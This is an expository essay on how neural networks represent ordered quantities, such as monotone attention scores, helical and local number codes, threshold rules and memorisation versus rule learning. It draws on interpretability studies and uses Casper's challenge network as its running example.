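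The best example of a monotone score inside a transformer comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The networks were right about 99.9% of the time. Each one gives every token an attention score that increases with the token's size and hardly depends on anything else, and then copies the token that gets the most attention. Each increase of 1 in the integer adds about 1.24 to the score on average, which the softmax turns into a ratio of e^1.24, or about 3.4, so a 7 gets about 12 times as much attention as a 5.

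Gross and colleagues used this account to prove lower bounds on accuracy. One proof split the network into its components, checked each one exhaustively, and guaranteed 95% on average. A much shorter proof relied more on the account and guaranteed about 70%. The shortfall arises because a proof has to assume that small irregularities in the weights combine in the worst possible way. The monotone score describes these networks well but doesn't explain those irregularities.

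The training labels explain much of this success. Any two numbers can appear in the same sequence, and the correct answer then depends on which is larger. The task therefore penalises misordering any pair of neighbouring numbers, including 30 and 31, which Casper's labels leave tied.

In language models, the order has to come from text. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions in a model's activations that encode properties such as a person's year of birth. They call a representation monotonic if moving along one direction always corresponds to a larger value, such as a later birth year. Using seven directions in the activations of Meta's Llama 2 13B, they predicted the birth years the model gave for 1,000 people with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The same method failed when they shuffled the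 labels.

They then pushed the activations along single directions, in 80 steps, and asked the model for the property again. For 100 people and places not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the answer was 0.84 for birth year and 0.65 for population. It was only 0.55 for longitude, which wraps around at 180 degrees and so has no single order.

Large reversals can occur despite these averages. The model correctly gave 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's year of birth. Pushing backwards along one direction changed the answer to 1619, but pushing harder raised it to 1888, even though the correlation for that direction was 0.91. The pushes also changed properties they weren't aimed at, with an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the intended ones. Part of what Heinzerling and Inui found may be a general direction for "more" and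 "less". Still, unlike a probe alone, their experiments provide evidence that a monotone internal direction can affect a model's answers.

### Waves and local codes

More recent studies have found that an ordered direction is usually only part of how a network represents numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) analysed how three language models add numbers from 0 to 99, and described each number's representation as a helix, meaning a straight line combined with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In one of the models, GPT-J, the score along the direction of greatest variation is close to linear from 0 to 99 but breaks sharply at 100, so it is monotone over only part of its range.

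To test which parts of the helix mattered, the researchers replaced a number's activations with those predicted by a fitted curve and measured how far this moved GPT-J towards the right answer. The real activations scored 8.34, the full helix 7.21, the circles without the line 6.83, and a non-repeating polynomial 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order, used as a permutation baseline, had no effect. The line therefore added little to the circles' effect on addition. However, the circle with period 100 also carries rough information about size, so the model may not need a separate line for that.

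Codes of this kind are very common. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model and word embedding they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in ordinary text. But such a pattern isn't always usable. In a transformer, a linear probe could quite reliably read off a number's remainder on division by 10. In an LSTM, an older kind of network, the pattern with period 10 was stronger, but the probe did no better than chance because other differences between the numbers obscured it. A visible upward trend may not be usable either.

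Networks can also use a local code, in which each feature responds to a limited range of values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line. They found ten features for this count. One responds to counts of about 35 to 55, another to about 45 to 65, and so on, with wider ranges for larger counts. Most of the features rise and then fall as the count increases, so they aren't monotone.

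A linear probe nevertheless predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. A simplified example shows how this is possible. Its features are centred on 0, 10, 20 and so on, and each falls linearly from 1 at its own centre to zero at its neighbours' centres. At a count of 44, the feature centred on 40 is 0.6 and the one centred on 50 is 0.4. A probe that multiplies each feature by its centre and adds the results gets 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 44. It recovers every count exactly, although no feature between the two ends is monotone. A successful probe therefore shows that a monotone score can be computed from the features, but not whether the network computes one.

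Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why representing the count along a single line wouldn't be enough. First, to fit 150 counts on a line, the network would need either very large activations or very small gaps between counts. Second, an attention head compares two positions by multiplying their codes. If both codes were single numbers, the product would keep increasing with the count, with no natural point at which to insert a line break. The second reason doesn't apply to Casper's network, where the MLP can compare x and y. The MLP adds their contributions before the ReLU, and a sum such as y − 64.5 has a natural threshold at zero.

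Something similar happens towards the last layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly separate sets of directions, each with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a network can go from a local code to something close to an additive score with one threshold, and which one we find depends on the layer we examine.

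Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, counted both kinds of feature among the 20 that varied most with each quantity in two of Google's Gemma models. For the depth of nested brackets, four were monotone in the smaller model and five in the larger. For the size of a number, measured in powers of ten, none were monotone in either model, while 10 to 12 were selective, meaning their peak was more than three times their average. A probe could still predict the size moderately well on new text (R² of about 0.54 to 0.55). The features came from a separate tool that breaks activations down into parts, so a different breakdown might have produced different counts.

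*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why curved codes are so widespread. It observes that how often two years appear near each other in text depends mainly on the number of years between them, and proves that word embeddings trained on such data vary in waves along each main direction, with faster waves along weaker directions. A probe can combine the waves to recover the year, and each faster wave makes the result more precise. Casper's network has no text to learn from, but its labels for y have a loosely similar structure, because nearby columns mostly agree. Its embeddings might therefore be curved even if the network has learned nothing about numbers beyond which columns are alike.

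### Order that the network can read and order that it uses

Researchers who look for a single strong direction in current language models often find the numbers roughly in order along it. In *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a study of models that process both text and images, the rank correlation for the numbers 1 to 100 averaged 0.92 in the stronger group of models and 0.64 in the weaker group. In LLaVA-OV-7B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3VL-8B, this direction accounted for only about 27% to 35% of the variation between numbers. Other directions can encode other properties. For example, *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports separate axes in Qwen2.5-Math for a number's size and for whether it is odd or even.

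The spacing in the stronger models was closer to logarithmic than to even. Cacioli found the same in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by comparing the distances between numbers from 1 to 1,000, and confirmed with 10,000 random shuffles that the match was not due to chance. A logarithm is monotone, so a rank correlation can't distinguish logarithmic from even spacing, but the difference matters for thresholds. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 4 and 5 is about 14 times the gap between 64 and 65. A network with this spacing and a fixed amount of noise would place low thresholds much more precisely than high ones.

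Cacioli also tested whether the models used this order to judge which of two quantities was larger. In early layers, where the order was least clear, pushing the activations along the direction for size had about 4.1 times the effect of pushing them in random directions. In later layers, where the order was clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. Both models also had logarithmic codes for durations and distances, yet they compared durations and distances no better than chance. The pushes were linear, so they might not disturb a network's use of a curved code. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a network follows a rule because its activations form a neat number line.

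Casper's network is small enough to avoid this problem. With attention frozen, each neuron receives one number for each value of y. We can measure how monotone these 113 numbers are as y goes from 0 to 112, and change them to see which answers flip.

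## Combining thresholds into a boundary

The claim's third premise is that the network compares scores with thresholds and combines the results. The simplest case has one score, y − c(x), where c(x) is the cutoff for row x, and the rule outputs 1 when the score is above zero. In rows 26 to 31 of Casper's grid, this rule's boundary is a staircase that moves two or three columns right with each row. If the cutoffs varied erratically from row to row, the boundary would be jagged, but each row would still change from 0 to 1 at most once.

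A ReLU neuron can apply this rule by computing max(0, y − c(x)). Its input, y − c(x), is additive in x and y, like the neuron inputs in Casper's network when attention is frozen. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* suggests that the network uses such neurons in pairs. In row 30, one neuron would compute roughly y − 20.5 and push the output toward 1, while another would compute roughly 20.5 − y and push it toward 0.

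These votes are weakest next to the cutoff. The vote for 1 has a strength of 0.5 at y = 21 and 91.5 at y = 112, so it takes a much smaller error in the cutoff or stray contribution from another neuron to change the answer at 21 than at 112.

### What one threshold cannot draw

As we saw earlier, the labels of rows 16 and 30 can't come from a single additive score with one threshold, because they cross:

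| | y = 10 | y = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 16 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 30 | 0 | 1 |

With one score, the row with the larger a(x) would score higher in both columns, so these labels need at least two rules.

This argument doesn't depend on the numerical order of the tokens or require a or b to be monotone, so it also applies to single neurons. With attention frozen, none of the 1,024 neurons in Casper's network can be active at (16, 10) and (30, 60) and inactive at the other two pairs, whatever its weights are.

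Conversely, if a finite table of labels contains no crossing pattern, one additive score with one threshold can reproduce it. Mathematicians call such a table a Ferrers relation or a biorder. *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds* (Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet, 2006) proves both directions.

For a finite table, we can build the score by counting. If the table has no crossing pattern, its rows are nested, meaning that of any two rows, one has a 1 everywhere the other does. We write a(x) for the number of 1s in row x and rank the columns from most 1s to fewest, breaking ties in any way. Each row then has its 1s in the top a(x) columns, so the label is 1 exactly when the score, a(x) minus the column's rank, is at least zero. Among rows 26 to 31, for example, row 30 has 92 ones. If we break ties so that column 112 ranks first, column 21 ranks 92nd and has label 1,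 while column 20 ranks 93rd and has label 0.

With two inputs, x and y, a monotone labelling never needs more than one additive threshold. If the label never falls as x increases, whatever the value of y, then the row of labels for each value of x has a 1 everywhere the row before it does. No two rows can therefore cross, with each having a 1 where the other has a 0. With more than two inputs, a monotone labelling can need more than one threshold.

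### Joining a rising rule and a falling rule

Row 16 is 1 from y = 2 to y = 48. We can describe it with a rising rule, y > 1.5, and a falling rule, y < 48.5, joined by AND. Two ReLU neurons and a constant can do this:

0.25 − max(0, 1.5 − y) − max(0, y − 48.5)

For y from 2 to 48, both neurons output 0 and the total is 0.25. At y = 1 or y = 49, one of them outputs 0.5, lowering the total to −0.25. Either neuron alone can make the total negative, so the label is 1 only when both output 0.

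For an OR, the neurons add to the total and the constant is negative. For example, row 9 is 1 at y = 0 and from y = 43 onward, and the total max(0, 0.5 − y) + max(0, y − 42.5) − 0.25 is positive for exactly those values.

AND and OR are special cases of a weighted vote. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* builds the rows of Casper's grid from a few kinds of vote, such as a vote for 1 across a whole row or a vote for 0 from some point to the right-hand end. For a row like row 9, it combines a vote for 1 with weight 1 across the whole row, a vote for 0 with weight 2 from y = 1 onward, and a vote for 1 with weight 2 from y = 43 onward. Counting votes for 0 as negative, the totals are 1 at the left, −1 in the middle and 1 at the right.

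If each row can have its own cutoffs, a rising rule AND a falling rule can fit a labelling if and only if the 1s in each row form a single unbroken interval or the row has no 1s. Within a row, the rising rule outputs 1 from some point on and the falling rule outputs 1 up to some point, so their overlap is a single interval or empty. Conversely, we can fit any interval by placing the rising rule's cutoff just before it and the falling rule's cutoff just after it. Row 16 therefore fits, but row 9 doesn't.

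Working through the labelling program row by row shows how much of the grid each combination can cover. The last two columns of this table give the fewest mistakes the rules could make with the best cutoffs for each row.

| Labels as y increases | Rows | Example | Mistakes, one rising rule | Mistakes, rising AND falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 32 | 112 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1 | 11 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
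| 0, then 1 | 36 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, then 0 | 14 | 98 | 519 | 0 |
| 0, then 1, then 0 | 11 | 16 | 228 | 0 |
| 1, then 0, then 1 | 9 | 9 | 52 | 41 |
| Total | 113 | | 799 | 41 |

A single rising rule in y could get at most 93.7% of the 12,769 pairs right, while a rising rule AND a falling rule could get 99.7%. Casper's network makes roughly 180 mistakes, so it's too accurate to be using only one rising rule, but two rules could exceed its accuracy. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also describe the network as an AND of two additive scores with thresholds, although they don't require either score to be monotone.

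A third neuron makes the fit exact. The total

0.25 − max(0, c(x) − y) − max(0, y − d(x)) + 100 × max(0, e(x) − y)

has the right sign for all 12,769 pairs if we choose the three cutoffs c, d and e separately for each row. In row 9 they could be 42.5, 113 and 0.5. At y = 0 the total is then 0.25 − 42.5 + 50 = 7.75, and at y = 1 it is −41.25. A network with 1,024 neurons thus has far more capacity than this boundary needs. That doesn't tell us whether training finds anything so economical.

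Training can reach different combinations even for the smallest crossing pattern, exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs x and y is 1 and the other is 0. One solution joins the scores x − y and y − x with OR, since max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x) is above 0.5 only when the inputs differ. Another compares the single score x + y with two thresholds, since max(0, x + y) − 2 × max(0, x + y − 1) is 0, 1 and 0 when x + y is 0, 1 and 2. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) analyses 296 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons that learned this task, and finds six qualitatively distinct solutions. So we can infer from the labels that one additive threshold isn't enough, but not which combination a network has learned.

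### The right boundary with the wrong score

In the three-neuron construction above, the total is often far from 0 or 1. For row 112, where every label is 0, setting c to 113 gives totals of −112.75 at y = 0 and −0.75 at y = 112. This matters a great deal if we expect the network's score to be close to the rule's answer of 0 or 1, but not if we use only the sign of the total.

*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) separates these two goals. A decision tree classifies by testing one input at a time against a threshold, so its regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Kumar asked how well ReLU networks with one hidden layer can represent such boxes, and measured complexity by Radon total variation, which is roughly the smallest total weight such a network would need to compute a function, with no limit on its number of neurons.

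A score that is exactly 1 inside a box and 0 outside has infinite complexity. With one input, climbing from 0 to 1 over a distance ε requires a slope of 1/ε, so the weights have to grow without limit as ε shrinks. Sloping the sides solves the problem for one input, but generally not for two or more. One explanation is that a ReLU neuron bends the score along an entire line, whereas the side of a box stops at the corner, so other neurons have to cancel the rest of the bend. Blurring the box evenly in all directions gives a finite complexity, but Kumar's upper bound on it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

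Matching only the boundary is much easier. Kumar constructed a smooth score with finite complexity that equals 1 inside the box and is lower everywhere outside, so a cutoff at 1 recovers the box exactly. For a rectangle, four neurons are enough, one for each side. Each outputs zero inside the rectangle and makes the total negative beyond its side. The lines where the neurons bend continue past the corners, but the total is already negative there, so they don't affect the boundary.

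Kumar trained networks with five inputs and between 8 and 256 hidden neurons to recognise a box that filled about 60% of the input space. A complexity estimate based on the weights rose from 24.1 in the narrowest network to 374.8 in the widest. Replacing a fixed cutoff of 0 with the best cutoff on held-out data substantially improved the overlap between the predicted region and the real box, without changing the weights. Part of this gain is expected, because training pushes the score towards 0 outside the box and 1 inside it, which makes 0 a low cutoff.

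Casper's network avoids the worst of this difficulty. Its boundary runs between whole numbers, such as 64 and 65, so the score can change gradually between them instead of jumping. It also doesn't have to output exactly 0 or 1, because its answer depends only on which of two scores is higher. But Kumar's distinction still affects how we test for rules in the network. Very different scores can produce the same boundary, so correct answers don't confirm a proposed score, and a 0-or-1 rule may still be right even if it matches the network's raw score poorly.

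### Monotone rules that no points card can express

With four inputs, some monotone rules can't be written as additive thresholds. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have both a steady job and savings, or both a guarantor and a deposit. If we call these conditions p, q, r and s, the rule is (p AND q) OR (r AND s). The rule is monotone because meeting one more condition never turns an approval into a refusal, but no additive threshold is equivalent to it.

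However, no points card can apply this rule. Let P, Q, R and S be the points for the four conditions and T the pass mark. The lender approves an applicant with only p and q, and one with only r and s, so P + Q and R + S are both above T, and P + Q + R + S is more than 2T. But the lender refuses an applicant with only p and r, and one with only q and s, so P + R and Q + S are each at most T, and the same sum is at most 2T. This contradiction comes from the crossing pattern again, with p and s as the rows and q and r as the columns.

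The lender's rule is unate, meaning monotone in each input, but it isn't a threshold function, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a fixed number. Every threshold function is unate, because increasing an input with a positive weight can only raise the sum, and increasing one with a negative weight can only lower it. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists how many functions of each kind there are for inputs of 0 or 1, under *Number of bipolar Boolean functions* ("bipolar" means unate) and *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*.

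| Inputs | All functions | Unate | Threshold | Threshold as a share of unate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 104 | 100% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2,170 | 1,882 | 87% |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 230,540 | 94,572 | 41% |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 499,596,550 | 15,028,134 | 3% |

With two inputs, the only functions that aren't unate are exclusive-or (the example in OEIS's *Number of inequivalent unate functions of n or fewer variables*) and its opposite. Up to three inputs, the unate functions and the threshold functions are the same, but with six, only about 3% of unate functions are threshold functions. So finding that a larger network's output is monotone in each input rules out almost every possible function, but doesn't show that the network computes a threshold function.

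The two kinds of evidence therefore have to be considered separately in networks larger than Casper's. In his network, any part of the grid where the labels are monotone in x or in y has an exact points card, but a network with dozens of inputs might be monotone in all of them and still need many scores.

### Networks made only of rising parts

A network can be made monotone by requiring every weight to be zero or positive. Each neuron's output then never falls as an input increases, so the network's output never falls either. The biases, which are constants added to each neuron's weighted sum, can still be negative. Mikulincer and Reichman (2024) studied what such networks can compute on real-number inputs in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*.

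A ReLU network without negative weights can't compute every monotone function. A ReLU neuron's output is convex, meaning its slope never decreases. Adding convex functions with positive weights gives another convex function, and so does passing a convex function through a ReLU. The network's output can therefore become steeper but can never level off. Mikulincer and Reichman give the example of the square root of x for x between 0 and 1. The network always misses it by at least 1/8 somewhere, whatever its size and depth.

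One negative weight is enough to make an output level off. For example, max(0, y − 20) − max(0, y − 21) is 0 up to y = 20, rises to 1 at y = 21 and stays there. This function is monotone even though its second neuron has a negative output weight, so negative weights in a trained network are not evidence against a monotone rule.

Step units, which output 1 when their input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, can level off by themselves, but they need more layers when negative weights aren't allowed. Mikulincer and Reichman use three points to show this. The network should output 0 at (2, 0), 0 at (0, 2) and 1 at (1, 1), which is consistent with a monotone function. A unit that switches on at (1, 1) compares the sum of its two weights with its threshold. Doubling the larger weight gives at least as large a number, so the unit must also switch on at (2, 0) or (0, 2). If one layer of these units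 feeds a weighted sum, the outputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be 0.5 or more. (A constant added to the output doesn't help.)

An extra layer can express the missing AND. One step unit checks whether x is at least 1, another checks whether y is at least 1, and a unit in the second layer adds their outputs and outputs 1 only if the total is 2. This separates (1, 1) from the other two points. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers are enough to fit any set of examples whose labels are consistent with a monotone function.

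Every part of the network is a rising threshold rule, but the network labels new cases by comparing them with stored training examples. For each example, the first layer has one unit per input, which checks whether the new case's value is at least as large as the example's. The second layer joins these checks with AND, so it has one unit per example that switches on when the new case equals or exceeds that example on every input. The third layer uses ORs to find the highest-ranked example that qualifies, and the final layer outputs its label. For n examples with two inputs, this takes 4n neurons.

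Avoiding negative weights can also require many more neurons. Mikulincer and Reichman describe a monotone function that a network of step units can approximate with a number of neurons that grows polynomially with the number of inputs if negative weights are allowed, but exponentially if they aren't. Ordinary training allows negative weights, so even when the target is monotone, we have no reason to expect a network to build it entirely out of rising parts.

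### How many rules are too many

The claim that a network combines monotone rules is empty if it may use any number of them, because every labelling of the grid, like every labelling of a single sequence, is the difference of two monotone functions. Even if coin tosses set the label f(x, y) of each of the 12,769 pairs to 0 or 1, f falls by at most 1 when x or y increases by 1. Since x + y rises by exactly 1 in the same step, f(x, y) + x + y never falls in either input. Subtracting x + y, which also never falls, gives back f.

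Threshold rules can also form a lookup table. The four rules x > 15.5, x < 16.5, y > 9.5 and y < 10.5, joined by AND, pick out the single integer pair (16, 10). Joining enough of these boxes with OR reproduces any labelling of the pairs.

If we set no limit, the premise is trivially true of Casper's network. With attention frozen, each of its 1,024 neurons switches on when an additive score passes a threshold, and the readout takes a weighted sum of their outputs. The frozen network is therefore a weighted vote of 1,024 threshold rules even before training.

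The claim therefore has to limit the number of rules. This limit restricts which labels the network can produce if the rules follow the numerical order of y, because each rule then changes its answer at most once along a row. However the network combines them, k rules can change the label at most k times along a row. Labels assigned by coin toss would change about 56 times in an average row and would need at least that many rules. The labels in Casper's program change at most twice along any row, and three rules reproduce them exactly.

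Three rules still require three cutoffs for each of the 113 rows, or 339 numbers. That is far fewer than 12,769 labels, but the network could have learned each cutoff separately from the training pairs in its row. A stronger version of the claim would also limit how freely the cutoffs can vary. For example, the formula x⁴/40,000 gives all six cutoffs in rows 26 to 31.

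## Rule, interpolation and memorisation

The claim's fourth premise is that a network gets unseen pairs right because of its scores and thresholds, not because it has stored the labels of similar pairs. If a network fits each row's cutoff separately, it's unclear whether to call the result a rule or a compact record of the training labels. To tell the two apart, we have to compare what each predicts for pairs outside the training set.

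### Four ways to label a pair

Memorisation means giving correct answers that depend on stored training cases and don't carry over to unseen ones. A lookup table with one entry for each training pair and no others is the purest case.

Compressed storage holds the training labels in less space than one entry per pair would take. For example, row 40 has about 56 training labels, but "0 up to 64, then 1" describes them all. This description also labels the row's unseen pairs, so compression can produce correct answers on them as a side effect.

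An interpolating network labels an unseen pair based on the training pairs that it represents as close to that pair. For example, if (40, 70) and (40, 72) have label 1, it gives (40, 71) label 1 too.

A rule has a few parameters that apply to many cases, so training pairs in one part of the grid determine the labels in another. The formula x⁴/40,000 is a rule in this sense, because one constant sets the cutoff in many rows.

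| Method | Unseen pairs scattered at random | An unseen block of pairs | Random training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Guesses | Guesses | Fits them, guesses elsewhere |
| Compressed storage | Right where the stored pattern continues | Right only if the pattern spans the block | Needs about as much room as a lookup table |
| Interpolation | Right except near cutoffs | Right near the edges, unreliable further inside | Fits them, guesses elsewhere |
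| Rule with few parameters | Right almost everywhere | Right if the other pairs fix the parameters | Can't fit them |

Casper's split chose the unseen pairs at random, the setting in which interpolation does best. A simple form of interpolation labels each unseen pair by its nearest training pair in the same row. Each cutoff falls in a gap of unseen pairs, with an average of one on each side, and this method places the boundary in the middle of the gap. It makes about two-thirds of a mistake per cutoff on average, so we'd expect about 60 mistakes over the grid's 90 cutoffs. Casper's network makes roughly 180, so its accuracy is no evidence against interpolation.

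Leaving out a block of pairs distinguishes a rule from interpolation more clearly. If the training set left out the 240 pairs in rows 26 to 31 and columns 5 to 44, the nearest training pairs in each of those rows would be at y = 4, with label 0, and y = 45, with label 1. The same method would put every cutoff halfway between them, at 24.5, and mislabel 45 pairs. A rule of the form y > kx⁴, with k fitted only to row 40's cutoff of 64.5, would label all 240 correctly.

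But a network that stored a separate cutoff for each row would do no better than interpolation, because the row's remaining pairs don't determine where in the gap its cutoff falls. A network that fails on a block may therefore still have thresholds, but no rule that connects them.

Training on random labels mostly tests capacity. With coin-toss labels, the best single rising cutoff in each row would match only about 60% of the training pairs. If Casper's network fitted such labels perfectly, that would show it can store thousands of arbitrary labels, but not that it memorised the labels when they had a pattern.

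### Storing many cases in few dimensions

A network can memorise more examples than it has neurons. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained small networks to compress inputs with 10,000 features, nearly all of them zero, into two hidden dimensions and then reconstruct the inputs. When there were few training examples, the features were scattered irregularly across the hidden plane, but the training examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. With T examples, each takes up 2/T of a dimension.

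With thousands of examples, the networks instead placed five of the features at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Between these two regimes, the error on new examples rose as the training set grew, then fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

Two outside researchers repeated the experiment. Adam Jermyn found the same regimes, but his networks began to learn general features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, who later concluded with Heimersheim that Casper's network had mostly memorised its labels, found double descent with a tenth as many features, with other training objectives, and with a ReLU between the layers.

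Jermyn also found that the switching point depended on how often each feature occurred in the training set. The switch came at roughly ten occurrences, and changing the penalty on large weights didn't move it. In Casper's training half, each number occurs about 56 times as x and 56 times as y, so by this standard the network had enough examples of each token to learn something general about it. But the toy networks had a very different task, and the pattern was less clean with more hidden dimensions.

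A network can also memorise some examples while learning general features. When one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, Jermyn's network stored that example alongside four general features. So neither a small number of neurons nor the presence of some general features rules out memorisation.

### Closeness has to be learned

Interpolation needs stored labels and nearby cases, but for a network that receives tokens, no cases are nearby at the start of training. Interpolation therefore does not clearly require fewer assumptions than a rule does.

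Random vectors in 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so all the tokens start out about equally far apart, and 31 is no closer to 30 than 97 is. Two pairs are similar only if they share a token. To label (30, 10), the network could use the training pairs in row 30, but they would all be equally close. Since 92 of the row's 113 labels are 1, a majority vote among those pairs would give 1, but the correct label is 0.

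The network has to learn which values of y are close before it can interpolate along a row. It can learn this from the labels. Columns 30 and 31 have the same label in every row, and in about 28 rows the pairs at both columns are in the training half. Training can therefore give the two tokens similar vectors without changing any answer, and if it does, a label learned at y = 30 also applies at y = 31.

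The learned code has to put numbers of similar size close together. If it grouped numbers by their last digit, (30, 20) would be closest to (30, 10), (30, 30), (30, 40) and so on, most of which have label 1, and the network would get (30, 20) wrong. But the code doesn't have to be monotone. A code that arranges numbers along a curve, or uses features that each respond to a limited range, also puts 30 next to 31.

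Interpolation therefore requires a learned code, and a monotone code is only one of the kinds that would work. Goldstein's account and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's both require orderly embeddings, so such embeddings aren't evidence for one account over the other. If the values of y lie evenly on a line and a row has one cutoff, a network that uses the nearest training pair will give exactly the same answers as one that has put a threshold midway between the last 0 and the first 1.

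Closeness along x helps only for some rows. Rows 25 and 32 would be useful neighbours for the missing block above, because they also go from 0 to 1, with cutoffs just below and just above those of the block. Rows 35 and 36 differ in 95 columns, so using one to predict the other would cause many errors. A network that interpolates between rows has to learn where numerical closeness helps, which is most of what a rule for x would have to capture.

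### Grokking

A network that groks fits its training data long before it generalises, and in the meantime it seems to lack a useful representation of its inputs. *Towards Understanding Grokking* attributes the delay to the embeddings. In a toy model of addition, Liu and colleagues counted how many pairs of problems with the same answer, such as 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, also had equal embedding sums. When these sums are equal, a network that learns the answer to one problem can also answer the other.

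Random embeddings have almost no such matches, while evenly spaced embeddings have all of them. Liu and colleagues used these matches to predict accuracy, and their predictions agreed well with the real accuracy. They also found that the embeddings became orderly sooner with more training data.

The delay before a network generalises depends on the training settings. Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder, and the penalty on the decoder's weights. Depending on these settings, the networks generalised promptly, generalised late, only memorised, or failed even to memorise. So a network can memorise its training data without generalising, even when the task has a simple rule.

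*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) tests more directly whether learning the code matters. Freezing the embedding layer at its random starting values kept the similarities between tokens unstructured and suppressed grokking. In the ordinary network, a pattern in these similarities appeared well before grokking was complete. This fits the argument about closeness. However, the result only shows where this network did its learning, because later layers in another network could in principle rearrange frozen embeddings into a useful code.

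A network can go on changing after it fits its training data. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes this process as norm minimisation among the weight settings that fit the data perfectly. A shared code can need less total weight than separate storage, so a penalty on weights can keep pushing a network towards the shared code after its training errors are gone.

### Holes in an unseen block

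A network can do well on scattered pairs left out of training but fail on a block of them, even when the task has an exact rule. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to add numbers from 0 to 99. When the sums left out of training were chosen at random, it got them all right. They then trained it on all sums except a square of 441 centred on 50 + 50. GPT-2 did well near the edges of the square but got the sums in the middle wrong. When they shrank the square to a side length of 10, this region of wrong answers disappeared.

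Each number and each answer in the square still appeared in many training sums (20 + 80 has the same answer as 50 + 50). A network with evenly spaced embeddings and a decoder that used only their sum would therefore show no drop in accuracy inside the square. Hu and colleagues conclude that these networks rely on nearby training cases. They also repeated an earlier grokking experiment on modular addition with some cases removed. Accuracy on unseen cases rose late in training but stayed far below accuracy on the training set.

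Larger models gave mixed results. Llama-2-7B, already trained on ordinary text, showed no clear hole when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on base-9 addition. A hole appeared when they replaced the digits with letters, so the model seems to have relied on what it had already learned about digits. GPT-3.5 was 97.5% accurate inside a square 300 numbers wide, compared with almost 100% with a random split.

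Hu and colleagues also count the GPT-3.5 result as evidence that the model relies on nearby training cases. But the middle of that square is 150 away from the nearest training number in either direction, so interpolation between close numbers can hardly explain such high accuracy there. The model could still have used training sums that were similar in another way, by sharing digits with the new ones.

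### Rules that ignore irrelevant features

Psychologists draw a related distinction between sorting things by a rule and comparing them with remembered examples, or exemplars. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) turned this distinction into a test for networks in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. They call a decision rule-based if it uses as few features as possible, and exemplar-based if it depends on similarity across all the features.

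Suppose green things are called "dax" and purple things "fep", whatever their shape. In one condition, called zero shot, the learner sees a green diamond and a purple diamond, then has to name a green circle. A learner that uses the colour rule and one that compares exemplars should both answer "dax", since the circle shares only its colour with anything they have seen. In the other condition, partial exposure, the learner also sees a purple circle called "fep". The rule learner still answers "dax". The exemplar learner has no preference, because the green circle resembles the green diamond in colour and the purple circle in shape.

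The drop in accuracy from zero shot to partial exposure measures how far a learner relies on exemplars. In a simple task with points on a plane, a linear model showed no drop, a model that explicitly uses similarity to its training cases showed a large one, and ReLU networks fell in between. Networks trained on real data showed drops too:

| Task | Irrelevant feature | Zero shot | Partial exposure |
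|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | The word "film" | 84% | 30% |
| Is a blond person male? | Blond hair | 75% | 60% |
| Is a male person blond? | Being male | 68% | 50% |

The networks therefore did better when a whole group of training examples was removed. But part of the drop for film reviews has another cause. Dasgupta and colleagues found that the network learned the word "film" more easily than the review's sentiment, and that accuracy was only about 20% when the two features predicted the label equally well.

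Additive scores can give rule-like behaviour in this test. The smallest weights that fit all three coloured shapes are 1 for green, −1 for purple and 0 for both shapes, so the green circle scores the same as the green diamond. In a kernel model with a conjunctivity factor α of 0.15 and no constant term, the conjunctive response lowers the green circle's score to about 0.74 in the zero-shot condition and 0.57 with partial exposure. But 0.57 is still on the correct side of zero, so this mechanism can't by itself explain an accuracy of 30%.

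The test is also narrower than the question about Casper's network. The test's rules ignore one feature altogether, while most of Casper's labels depend on both inputs. A network could compare y with a different cutoff in every row and still rely on irrelevant features elsewhere.

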